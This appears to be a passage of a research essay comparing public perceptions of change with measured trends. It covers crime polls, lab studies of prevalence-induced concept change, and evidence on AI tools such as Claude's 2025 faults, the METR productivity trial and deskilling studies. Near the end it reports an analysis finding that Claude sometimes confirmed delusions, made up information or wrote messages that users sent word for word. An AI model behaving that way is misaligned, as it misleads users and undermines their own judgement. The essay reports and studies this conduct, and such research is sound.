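The public did respond to the largest changes. In 2020 the murder rate rose by about a third and the share saying "more" rose by 14 points. In 2025 violent crime fell by almost a tenth and the share dropped by 15 points. Across the 16 polls, the correlation between the yearly change in the violent crime rate and the share saying "more" is about 0.6, but it falls to about 0.2 without 2020 and 2025. Lopez and Graham also find that the answers follow large shifts in homicide more closely than crime in general.

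Even the recent improvement in perceptions may be due as much to politics as to crime. Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, reports that the share of Republicans saying there was "more" crime fell from 90 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2026, after a Republican became president. The share of Democrats saying so rose from 29 to 45 per cent, although crime was falling at a near-record pace. In 27 of the 32 years Asher counts, supporters of the president's party were less likely than supporters of the other party to see a rise in crime.

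Lopez and Graham found a similar pattern among about 7,500 respondents from 2009 to 2021. People who approved of the president had 55 per cent lower odds of saying that national crime had risen, after adjustment for local crime rates, planned Christmas spending, views of the job market and other factors. Some of them may have approved of the president because they thought crime was down. Personal experience also mattered, since each additional type of crime that a respondent's household had suffered raised by about 30 per cent the odds of saying that national crime had risen.

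In 2024, 70 per cent of adults under 35 said that national crime had risen, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 55 or over, the reverse of the expected pattern. The gap is uncertain because the younger group had only 167 members, but older people's memories of a safer country clearly can't explain most of the error.

### The same question about people's own area

Far fewer people tell Gallup that crime has risen in their own area than say it has risen nationally. A majority reported a local rise in only 3 of the 16 polls with comparable FBI figures, and 33 per cent did in 2026. Newport suggests that people judge their own area from direct experience and from neighbours, but depend on the media for the rest of the country. Mastroianni and Gilbert propose the same kind of biased exposure to explain why people perceive moral decline.

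People are less pessimistic about crime in their own area, but their local answers don't seem to be a better guide to rising violence. On average, 43 per cent said "more" about their own area in the three years when national violent crime rose, and 45 per cent in the years when it fell. In 2020 that share fell by five points while murders rose sharply.

Those respondents may still have been right. Property crime fell by 7 per cent in 2020, and most people live in places where murder is rare even in a bad year. Lopez and Graham found that Gallup's three measures all rose with a county's property crime rate, but its violent crime rate made no significant difference once they adjusted for other factors. People may notice broken car windows on their street more readily than violence elsewhere in the county.

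### Fear of walking alone at night

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that answers to this question did not reflect a large rise in crime. He compared the 34 per cent of people who were afraid in the 1960s with 37 per cent recently, and said that violent crime was now about 2.5 times as high.

Both percentages, for 1965 and 2021, match Gallup's own series. The three-point gap between them could be sampling error. But fear varied much more in between. It rose from 31 per cent in 1967 to 48 per cent in 1982, stood at 43 per cent in 1993, and fell to 30 per cent in 2001. After reaching 40 per cent in 2023, it was back at 31 per cent in 2025. Fear did rise during the crime wave of the 1970s, so Alexander's comparison makes answers to the question look less responsive to crime than they were.

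His figure of 2.5 times for crime is harder to confirm. If the recent rate he used is the FBI's 2022 rate of about 390 per 100,000, the 1960s rate would be roughly 155, and the 2025 rate would be 2.1 times that. The starting year also matters. Crime was rising during the 1960s and Gallup first asked about fear in 1965, so a comparison that starts in 1960 would overstate how much crime grew while Gallup was asking.

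Part of the increase could also come from better recording. If police had recorded 40 per cent of violent crimes in the 1960s and 60 per cent now, the official rate would have grown by half with no change in violence. To explain the whole 2.5-fold rise, the share recorded would have to have grown from, say, 28 to 70 per cent. The victimisation survey can't show how much of the rise since the 1960s was real, because it began in 1973. Police are less likely to miss murder than any other violent crime, and the murder rate in 2025 matched that of 1955 and 1956. However, better medical care may now save people who would once have died.

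Fear has also fallen much less than violence. Between 1993 and 2024 the rate of violent victimisation fell by 71 per cent, while the share of people afraid fell only from 43 to 35 per cent. (Lopez and Graham date the earlier pair of figures to 1996 in one place, but the 43 per cent is Gallup's figure for 1993.) If fear had fallen in proportion to violence, about 12 per cent of people would have been afraid in 2024.

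One reason is that the question allows only yes or no. Someone who would feel slightly nervous near one underpass gives the same answer as someone who is afraid to leave the house, so fear can grow or ease a lot without changing the share who say yes.

### Habituation, moving away and changed habits

Levels of fear were similar in 1965 and 2021, although recorded crime was higher in 2021. People may have got used to the danger, moved away from it or changed how they live. Only the first of these explanations is a case of shifting baselines.

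At least 40 per cent of people were afraid in every poll from 1972 to 1993, and the figure came down only when crime did. Fear should have faded within a few years of the rise in crime if people had got used to it as quickly as Twitter users got used to unusual weather. People may still have got used to crime more slowly, particularly those born during the crime wave, who never knew safer streets.

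Alexander's suggested explanation, the move to the suburbs, could keep the national figure steady even if fear rose in every kind of neighbourhood. Suppose that half the population lives in cities, where 50 per cent are afraid, and half in suburbs, where 20 per cent are, so the average is 35 per cent. Crime then rises, and fear grows to 65 per cent in cities and 25 per cent in suburbs. If three-quarters of people now live in suburbs, the average is still 35 per cent.

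In that case nobody has made a mistake, because Gallup asks about the area within a mile of home, and people who have moved are describing a different area. Gallup found in 2025 that city residents were more afraid than others, which fits this explanation, but testing it would require following the same neighbourhoods or the same people over decades.

If people go out less at night, crime rates could change more than their answers to Gallup's question about fear. Gallup asks whether people *would* be afraid to walk at night, so someone who stopped going out years ago can still say yes. But people who stay at home are harder to rob. If half as many people walk at night and half as many are robbed, the robbery rate halves even though each walk is as dangerous as before. This could help explain why fear has fallen so much less than victimisation since 1993. It can't explain why fear dropped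 by eight points in 2020, when people went out less because of the pandemic and murders rose.

### How the wording changes the answer

Gallup's 2024 poll put these questions to the same people, so differences in who answered can't explain the differences in the results. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was 61 percentage points in the share who said crime had increased nationally, 46 points in the share who said it had increased in their own area, and 17 points in the share who said they would be afraid to walk there at night. Politics influenced answers somewhat less when people were asked about their own area, and much less when they were asked about the present instead of a change.

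People can misjudge the safety of distant places even when asked only about the present. Gallup also asks Americans how safe they consider various large cities, most of which respondents don't live in. According to Asher, five of the six cities that people rated least safe in 2026 were on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. The ratings also divided sharply by party, unlike 20 years earlier.

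Questions about the national crime trend encourage declinism because few people can observe the whole country, and most rely on news, politics or a general sense that things are getting worse. Questions about safety near home draw more on what people know, but they don't involve a comparison with the past, and the places people are judging and their own habits can change. Taken alone, the answers about walking at night from 1965 and 2021 would suggest that crime had changed little, while the answers about the national trend would suggest that it had risen almost without a break since 1989.

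## Laboratory judgements when a problem becomes rarer

A pollster who asks about crime can't tell whether people mean the same thing by the word as they did ten years earlier. In a laboratory, researchers can change how common something is and see whether people then judge the same items differently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) did this in seven studies with Harvard University students, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Gilbert also co-wrote *The illusion of moral decline*.

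When examples of a category became rare, participants began to include things in it they had previously left out. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first study, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue. They pressed one of two keys to say whether each dot was blue, without feedback on their answers. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50 per cent for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 per cent from the 351st dot onwards.

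The first group judged the last 200 dots the same way as the first 200. People in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020), a later replication, found the same shift in young adults. In the first 200 trials, 19 per cent of them called a dot blue if it was a third of the way from purple to blue. In the last 200, 73 per cent did.

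Levari and colleagues then tested more complex judgements. They showed participants computer-generated faces, ranging from not very threatening to very threatening, and asked whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless.

In the last study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used ratings from a separate group to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The study compared responses to different proposals with similar ratings, which is less exact than showing someone the same dot twice.

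| Study | What participants judged | Participants analysed | Share of the target | Change in judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots, after hearing that the share might vary | 21 | 50% to 6% | More dots called blue |
| 2 | Dots, after hearing that the share would fall | 39 | 50% to 6% | More dots called blue |
| 3 | Dots, with some people asked or paid to be consistent | 91 | 50% to 6% | More dots called blue |
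| 4 | Dots, with a gradual or sudden fall | 37 | 50% to 6% | More dots called blue |
| 5 | Dots, with a rise instead of a fall | 22 | 6% to 50% | Fewer dots called blue |
| 6 | Faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | More faces called threatening |
| 7 | Research proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | More proposals rejected |

The participant numbers include people for whom the share never changed, so only about ten people in the first study saw blue dots become rare. Each of them made 1,000 judgements, which makes the result more reliable than is usual with so few people, but they were all students at one university.

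Levari and colleagues point out that questions such as "Is this dot blue?" have no objectively correct answer. The studies therefore show that people's standards changed, but not whether the earlier or later standard was better.

### Warnings, payment and sudden changes

In the second study, the researchers told participants in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the participants still began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue.

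In the third, the researchers asked some participants to try to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again. They asked others to do the same and offered $10 each to the five most consistent people in the study. In the statistical model, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller with the request and the bonus than with no request or bonus, but about 27 per cent larger with the request alone. The bonus seems to have helped somewhat, but the odd result for the request alone and the weak incentive of a chance to win $10 make it hard to say how much people can resist the shift by trying.

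The fourth study compared the gradual fall with a sudden one from 50 to 6 per cent immediately after the 200th dot. The shift was almost the same size in both groups, so people's standards can move even when a change is abrupt. The study did not test how quickly each group adjusted.

### How one moving standard can produce both errors

In the fifth study, blue dots became more common instead of rarer, rising from 6 per cent to 50 per cent of the dots, and participants became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. The same tendency could therefore hide both improvement and deterioration.

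Suppose a participant initially calls a dot blue only if it comes from the blue half of the range. When the share of such dots falls from 50 to 6 per cent, she starts to call a third of the purple-half dots blue as well. She now calls about 37 of every 100 dots blue, so by her count the share has fallen by 13 percentage points, when it has fallen by 44. If the share instead rises from 6 to 50 per cent and she goes back to calling only blue-half dots blue, her count rises from about 37 to 50 of every 100.

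If the blue dots were acts of rudeness, a person judging them would miss most of the improvement when rudeness became rarer and most of the deterioration when it became more common. The first error looks like declinism and the second like a shifting baseline, but both come from judging each item against recent experience, as people do with the weather.

Levari and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason why most people believe the world is getting worse despite progress against poverty, illiteracy and violence. But a shifting standard can hide an improvement without making people see a decline. The participant in the example still counts fewer blue dots than before, and she would have counted the same number if her standard had kept pace exactly. She would conclude that things had got worse only if her standard moved further than conditions did, or if she had another bias, such as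 an overly favourable memory of the past.

The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they thought blue dots had become rarer. Participants in the second study had been told that blue dots would become rarer, and they changed their standards anyway. People can therefore apply a word more broadly while knowing that what it originally described has become less common.

The fifth study gives some support to the objection that ratings of other people's kindness could stay flat during a real decline. But it was the only one of the seven studies to test a rising share, and the about 11 people who saw the rise judged dots, not threats or unethical proposals.

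### Replications and exceptions

Devine and colleagues, including Levari, repeated the dot and ethics tasks with 60 adults aged 18 to 35 and 60 aged 60 or over. Both age groups shifted their standard for blue, but the older group shifted less. The share of young adults who called the same dot blue rose from 19 to 73 per cent, compared with a rise from 30 to 58 per cent among older adults. In the ethics task, the effect was statistically significant only among the young adults.

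If older people reported more decline mainly because their standards move, one might expect their standards to move more than younger people's. The smaller shift in older people fits better with Alexander's suggestion that people keep judging society by the values they grew up with. However, an experiment done in a single session can't show how firmly anyone holds a standard over 50 years.

Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) adapted the ethics task to mental illness in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*. They asked 138 students in Germany whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described part of a mental illness. When clear cases became rare, participants were more likely to judge that other statements described illness. The effect was small and only just statistically significant. The researchers calculated that a study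 of this size would detect such an effect only about 65 per cent of the time, so the result needs repeating.

Judgements of body size show that the effect depends partly on what people are judging. Dolan (2022) reports in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin, female bodies* that seeing an excess of thin bodies changed what women considered a normal weight. In their 2025 conference paper *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study in which changing the number of thin bodies did not affect young men's judgements. They treat this as evidence that social expectations influence the effect. However, the men's judgements did shift when the share of muscular bodies changed.

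Feedback on mistakes makes a larger difference. Before 2018, studies of searches for rare targets had mostly found the opposite of what Levari and colleagues reported. In a simulated airport baggage check, for example, people missed more guns and knives when these became rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feedback could explain the contradiction.

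In one experiment, people judged whether dots were blue, both with and without being told after each answer whether it was correct, as the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, the 51 participants in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rarer, as in the original studies, but with feedback they called fewer blue. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who did the task with feedback first showed no shift when they then did it without feedback.

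Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and become more cautious about saying it. Feedback therefore shifts the standard in the opposite direction, and can make people overlook a rare danger. People rarely get a definite answer after judging whether a remark is rude or a stranger is threatening, so the version without feedback is probably closer to most everyday judgements about society.

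Levari co-wrote two of these follow-up papers, but other researchers have also found the effect. Mühlbauer reports two replications with colours in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. *Prevalence-induced concept change*, FORRT's entry for the 2018 paper in a catalogue of proposed replications, still includes a call for collaborators to repeat the work with new data.

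### Recent items or previous answers?

One explanation, range-frequency theory, is that people judge an item by how far along the range of recent items it lies and by what share of those items it exceeds. Suppose blueness runs from 0 to 100 and a dot scores 45. When dots are spread evenly, it lies 45 per cent of the way along the range and is bluer than 45 per cent of the others. Once only 6 per cent of dots come from the blue half, it is still 45 per cent of the way along, but it is now bluer than about 85 per cent of the others. If people average the two figures, the dot's judged blueness rises from 45 to 65, and someone who calls anything above 50 blue will now call it blue.

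On this account, adding even bluer dots should reduce the shift, because the ambiguous dot would then lie lower in the range. Levari tested this in a 2022 paper, and Albrecht and Spektor report that widening the range reduced or removed the effect. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a few shocking crimes that stay in the news could keep people from treating minor offences as serious, even when serious crime is rare.

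Robert Wilson, a co-author of the study of older adults, explains the shift by the order in which people see items and give answers. In his model, the log odds of answering "blue" are the sum of four parts: a general leaning towards that answer, the colour of the current dot, the colours of recent dots and the person's recent answers. The most recent dots and answers count most. After a run of purple dots, an ambiguous one looks bluer by contrast, which increases the shift. But people also tend to repeat their previous answer, and because most recent answers will have been "not blue", this reduces the shift.

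Devine and colleagues found that older adults repeated their answers slightly more than young adults in the dot task, which could explain part of the age difference. The model showed no such difference in the ethics task, although older adults also responded differently from young adults there. Older adults took longer over each judgement in both tasks, so they may have thought more carefully, or the longer gaps between items may have weakened the contrast.

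Mühlbauer found that range-frequency theory and a model in which people continually adjust their cut-off could both predict the size and timing of the shift, so the existing results don't clearly favour either. She also found that changing the mix of colours altered how similar the colours seemed in a task that didn't involve judging whether anything was blue. This suggests that people aren't only trying to keep their number of "yes" answers steady.

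Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on similar sequences, and its cut-off moved in the opposite direction. When one category became rare, the network recognised only 61 per cent of its members. They conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. But they trained the network with correct labels, so it resembles the participants who received feedback more than those who did not.

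People's confidence may also matter. Ammalainen and Eppinger tested 81 people in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* and found that those who were more confident before the target became rare made fewer false alarms afterwards. The researchers measured confidence but did not change it, so they can't tell whether confidence kept people's standards steady or people with steadier standards were more confident.

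### From minutes to decades

According to Devine and colleagues, the original participants had less than a second between dots and about five seconds between research proposals. The ethics task, which used the proposals, had the longest gaps and the smallest effects. Outside the laboratory, people may make similar judgements days or months apart. The shift could disappear over such intervals if it depends on contrast with the last few items, or last for years if people store a general impression of what is typical. Albrecht and Spektor say that researchers don't yet know whether the change is lasting or temporary.

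The experiments show that people can change a standard without growing old, forgetting their youth or hearing misleading news, since the researchers controlled what participants saw and the change happened within one session. They can't show how much this process contributes to changes in public opinion over several decades. Levari and colleagues note that a 1960 dictionary defined "aggression" as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while the word can now include making too little eye contact. The meaning may have widened because aggression became rarer, but people may also have learned to recognise harms that earlier generations ignored.

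Other influences can be much stronger. A broader idea of crime could help explain why Americans remained worried as crime fell, but not why Republicans and Democrats changed their answers in opposite directions after a new president took office. People outside the laboratory also have aids that the participants lacked, such as legal definitions and written records of earlier decisions. An ethics board could mix some of its old proposals, unlabelled, with new ones to check whether it still reached the same decisions.

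## AI tools: what users noticed and what was measured

The experiments with dots and faces each lasted one session, but people use AI tools for months or years. They complain that a chatbot has got worse, say it saves them time, and worry that it is weakening their skills. Companies and researchers have checked a few of these beliefs against records.

### Complaints about GPT-4

In 2023, users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had deteriorated since its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, but both models had improved at some tasks and worsened at others.

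Critics replied that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. If a model starts putting a sentence of explanation above its code, a test that runs the whole answer as a program will fail every time, even though the code is as good as before. Users who paste the answers straight into a program have a fair complaint, but they would be wrong to conclude that the model can no longer write code.

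A model's answers also vary without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who asked the same version the same questions again and reported that its answers differed at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. A user who gets a worse answer the second time may be seeing only this variation. Users also can't tell from a model's name whether it has changed, because a provider can keep the name when it updates the model. The same paper cites a 2026 test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months while the name stayed the same.

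### Three faults in Claude

In a better-documented case, the AI company Anthropic confirmed that users of its chatbot Claude had been right to complain. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude.

| Fault | When it began | What went wrong | Models affected | When Anthropic corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Some answers were worse | Sonnet 4 | Fix released 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
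| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| Error in selecting words | 25 or 26 August | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 to 12 September |

Anthropic gives the share of requests affected only for the first fault. This fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server during this period.

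Some users fared much worse than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. If 1,000 users each made 100 requests and 0.8 per cent went wrong, there would be 800 bad requests. Spread at random, they would reach about 550 users, mostly one or two each. If the same users were sent to the wrong server every time, eight would get only bad requests and the other 992 would get none. The real pattern lay in between, which helps explain why Anthropic received contradictory reports.

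Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the server change, but the company did not connect the two at the time. According to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

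### Why the company's tests missed the faults

Anthropic says its tests missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since said it will test continuously on the systems that serve the public, where the first fault occurred.

Even a test on those systems could have missed the fault. If Claude normally answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly but only 60 per cent when a request goes to the wrong server, a fault in 0.8 per cent of requests lowers the average score by 0.16 points. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16 per cent of requests, the average would fall by 3.2 points. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by almost 2 points, so the company could have dismissed even the larger fall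 as noise. A user who saw Thai characters in the middle of an English answer could tell from that one answer that something was wrong.

The incident shows that users can detect a real deterioration before the company that runs the system does, but it is little evidence of how often they are right. Anthropic does not say how many people complained, how many of them had received faulty answers, or how many complain in a month when nothing is wrong. Without that last figure, nobody can calculate a false alarm rate. Companies also have more reason to publish a detailed account when they find a fault than when they investigate complaints and find nothing.

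The record also comes from Anthropic, which denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this. Even if it is true, users could have been right that the answers had got worse but wrong about the reason.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People seem to be much worse at judging how an AI tool affects their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI.

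Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. After the study, they believed the reduction had been 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists predicting a reduction of 39 per cent and machine learning specialists 38 per cent.

The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task, and these contradicted their overall impression. Their forecasts for individual tasks were also informative, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so to judge AI's effect they had to imagine how long the task would have taken the other way. Queensland's fishers were also less reliable about typical days than about good or poor ones.

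The developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. Some told the researchers that work took less effort with AI. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, and showing no visible activity. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that a preference for easier work caused the slowdown, but the lower effort could still explain why the developers didn't notice it.

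The 19 per cent figure applies to a narrow setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large and had strict standards. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable tools could speed up the same kind of work. The estimate also depends on a statistical adjustment, because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment, those tasks took 34 per cent longer.

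The developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They made this mistake even though they alternated between working with and without AI throughout the study, so they did not have to remember how they had worked years earlier. Their error was optimistic, whereas declinism would have led them to think that the new tool had made things worse.

### Colonoscopy after AI became routine

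Speed with a tool does not show how skilled someone is without it. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was switched off.

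Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study covered four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. Before the centres introduced AI in late 2021, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger than 6 points.

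The researchers compared an earlier period with a later one rather than exposing doctors to AI at random, so anything else that changed in between could have affected the result. Doctors might have been busier, for example, or seen patients with fewer adenomas. Age and sex do not seem to explain the fall, because the odds of finding an adenoma were about 27 per cent lower in the later period on the raw figures and 31 per cent lower after adjusting for age and sex. But the researchers could adjust only for what they had recorded. According to a media release published by Scimex, they stressed the limits of an observational study and called for more research.

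By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring about deskilling. Doctors may lose skill in some settings and gain it in others, perhaps depending on whether they rely on the AI's marks instead of looking for themselves or use them to learn where to look.

Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found, which can't show whether the doctors noticed any change in their own detection. A change would have been hard to notice. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day, and may never find out. Detection rates also vary by chance. If a doctor's true rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and the doctor compared 100 colonoscopies from before the change with 100 from after it, the later rate would be no lower than the earlier one about one time in six.

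### Learning less, and partly knowing it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learned and also asked them about their own learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a set of ready-made Python functions, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required it. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

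The group with AI did worse on the quiz and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the average scores as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but also describes the gap as 17 per cent. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The typical participant without AI met three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

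How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, close to the group without AI. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions.

On average, participants' sense of how much they had learned matched the quiz results. The group without AI reported learning more on a seven-point scale. Some people in the AI group wrote that they had felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Unlike the METR developers, they did not assume the tool had helped them in every way.

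However, participants answered these questions after the quiz. Someone who has just failed to explain how Trio handles errors has seen evidence that they didn't learn it, and people at work rarely face such a test. Only a quarter of participants left written comments, so those who felt lazy may not have been typical. Asking participants to predict their scores before they saw the quiz would better measure what people notice unaided.

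The trial also measured a failure to gain a skill rather than the loss of one, since nobody knew Trio at the start. Either could leave a profession less skilled, but an experienced programmer who lost a skill could in principle remember having been better, while a beginner who has always worked with AI has no such memory, much like the young fishers who had never seen a large grouper.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a smaller study that fits the same pattern. In it, 55 students wrote code with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of it. Immediately afterwards, 85 per cent of those without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48 per cent of those with it. Two days later the figures were 65 and 45 per cent, and 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line. However, people naturally remember less of what they did not write, and recalling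 a line is a poor measure of programming ability.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), 48 developers rated how they worked with and without AI. On average, they said they learned new programming languages less with AI, rating it 3.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7 without. Twenty-one gave a lower rating with AI, 20 gave the same rating and seven gave a higher one. The survey did not test what they had learned, so it shows only that a sizeable minority of them believed they were learning less. That belief may have come from observing themselves or from reading about the danger.

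### Conversations that users rate highly

People may also fail to notice a loss because they enjoy what causes it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used an AI model to look for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them word for word.

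Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values.

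The low ratings in that last group are less informative than they look, because the researchers identified such cases partly by users' expressions of regret. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude drafted is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The high ratings may mean that people failed to see a danger, but some users may have knowingly and gladly handed over a decision. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

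In the rated sample, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers applied the same criteria to every month, which avoids the problem of shifting standards. But the people giving ratings, or the kinds of conversation they rated, may have changed. If Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users would have complained about them less, and other kinds of conversation would have made up more of the sample. The AI classifier is also imprecise. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. An error of one level could turn a mild case into a moderate one, and the trend depends on that boundary.

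Sharma and colleagues exclude most loss of skill from their definition of disempowerment. They argue that a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is just as able to act on his values. Their results are therefore much more relevant to whether users object when they give up a judgement or decision than to whether users notice that they are losing an ability.

### Faults, misjudged effects and slow losses

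Neither case tests whether people notice a slow decline. The faults in Claude were sudden and lasted a few weeks, so users only had to remember what its answers had been like in July, which even someone with a short, moving baseline can do. The METR developers misjudged the present effect of a tool rather than a decline over time, and they would have made the same mistake if their skills had stayed the same.

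The colonoscopy study comes closest, but its two averages can't show whether detection fell gradually or dropped as soon as the AI was introduced. It also covered only about half a year, and a slower loss would be harder to see. If a doctor's detection rate without AI fell by one percentage point a year, it would take six years to match the fall measured in Poland. With 300 such colonoscopies a year, chance alone would typically move her annual rate up or down by more than two points, so even perfect records would not reveal the change from one year to the next.

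To test directly whether people notice changes in their own skills, researchers would have to test the same people without AI every year or so, and ask them before each test whether they thought they had improved or got worse. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes part of this, linking records of how people use AI to independent tests of what they can do alone. Fan argues that existing data can't establish whether AI is eroding skill formation across whole populations, because companies record what people do with AI but not what they could do without it.

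Getting people to put the AI tool aside may be the hardest part of testing how they work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, even though the researchers had explicitly warned them not to.

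## What decides which error people make

Americans usually say crime has risen when it has fallen, while people in the Black Forest often report no change in species that have become scarcer or more common. The table compares the seven cases to see what might explain such differences. A "good" here is anything people value, so a rise in crime counts as a decline in safety.

| Good | True trend | Timescale | Source of knowledge | Question | Error found | Quality of record |
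|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local wildlife and rivers | Mixed: some species fell and others rose, and Harbin's river fell and then recovered | Up to about 50 years | Mostly direct | Change, or past and present levels | Often "no change"; in Harbin, too much improvement | Fair: real counts, but over wide areas or with gaps |
| Fish catches | Down in Mexico and Brazil, flat for Philippine seahorses | Up to 60 years | Direct | Best or typical catches, and depleted species | Young fishers name few lost species; fishers overstate typical past catches | Good with logbooks, poor without |
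| Normal weather | Warmer in some American counties, cooler or steady in others | 2 to 8 years | Direct | None; researchers counted tweets | People stop remarking on unusual temperatures | Good for weather, weak for beliefs |
| Kindness and honesty | No clear fall | 10 to 70 years | Mostly hearsay | Change, and present level | People report a decline | Weak: repeated surveys and laboratory games |
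| Safety from crime | Better in most years since the early 1990s | One year per question | News for the country, more direct near home | Change, and present fear | People report a national rise in crime | Good, with some breaks |
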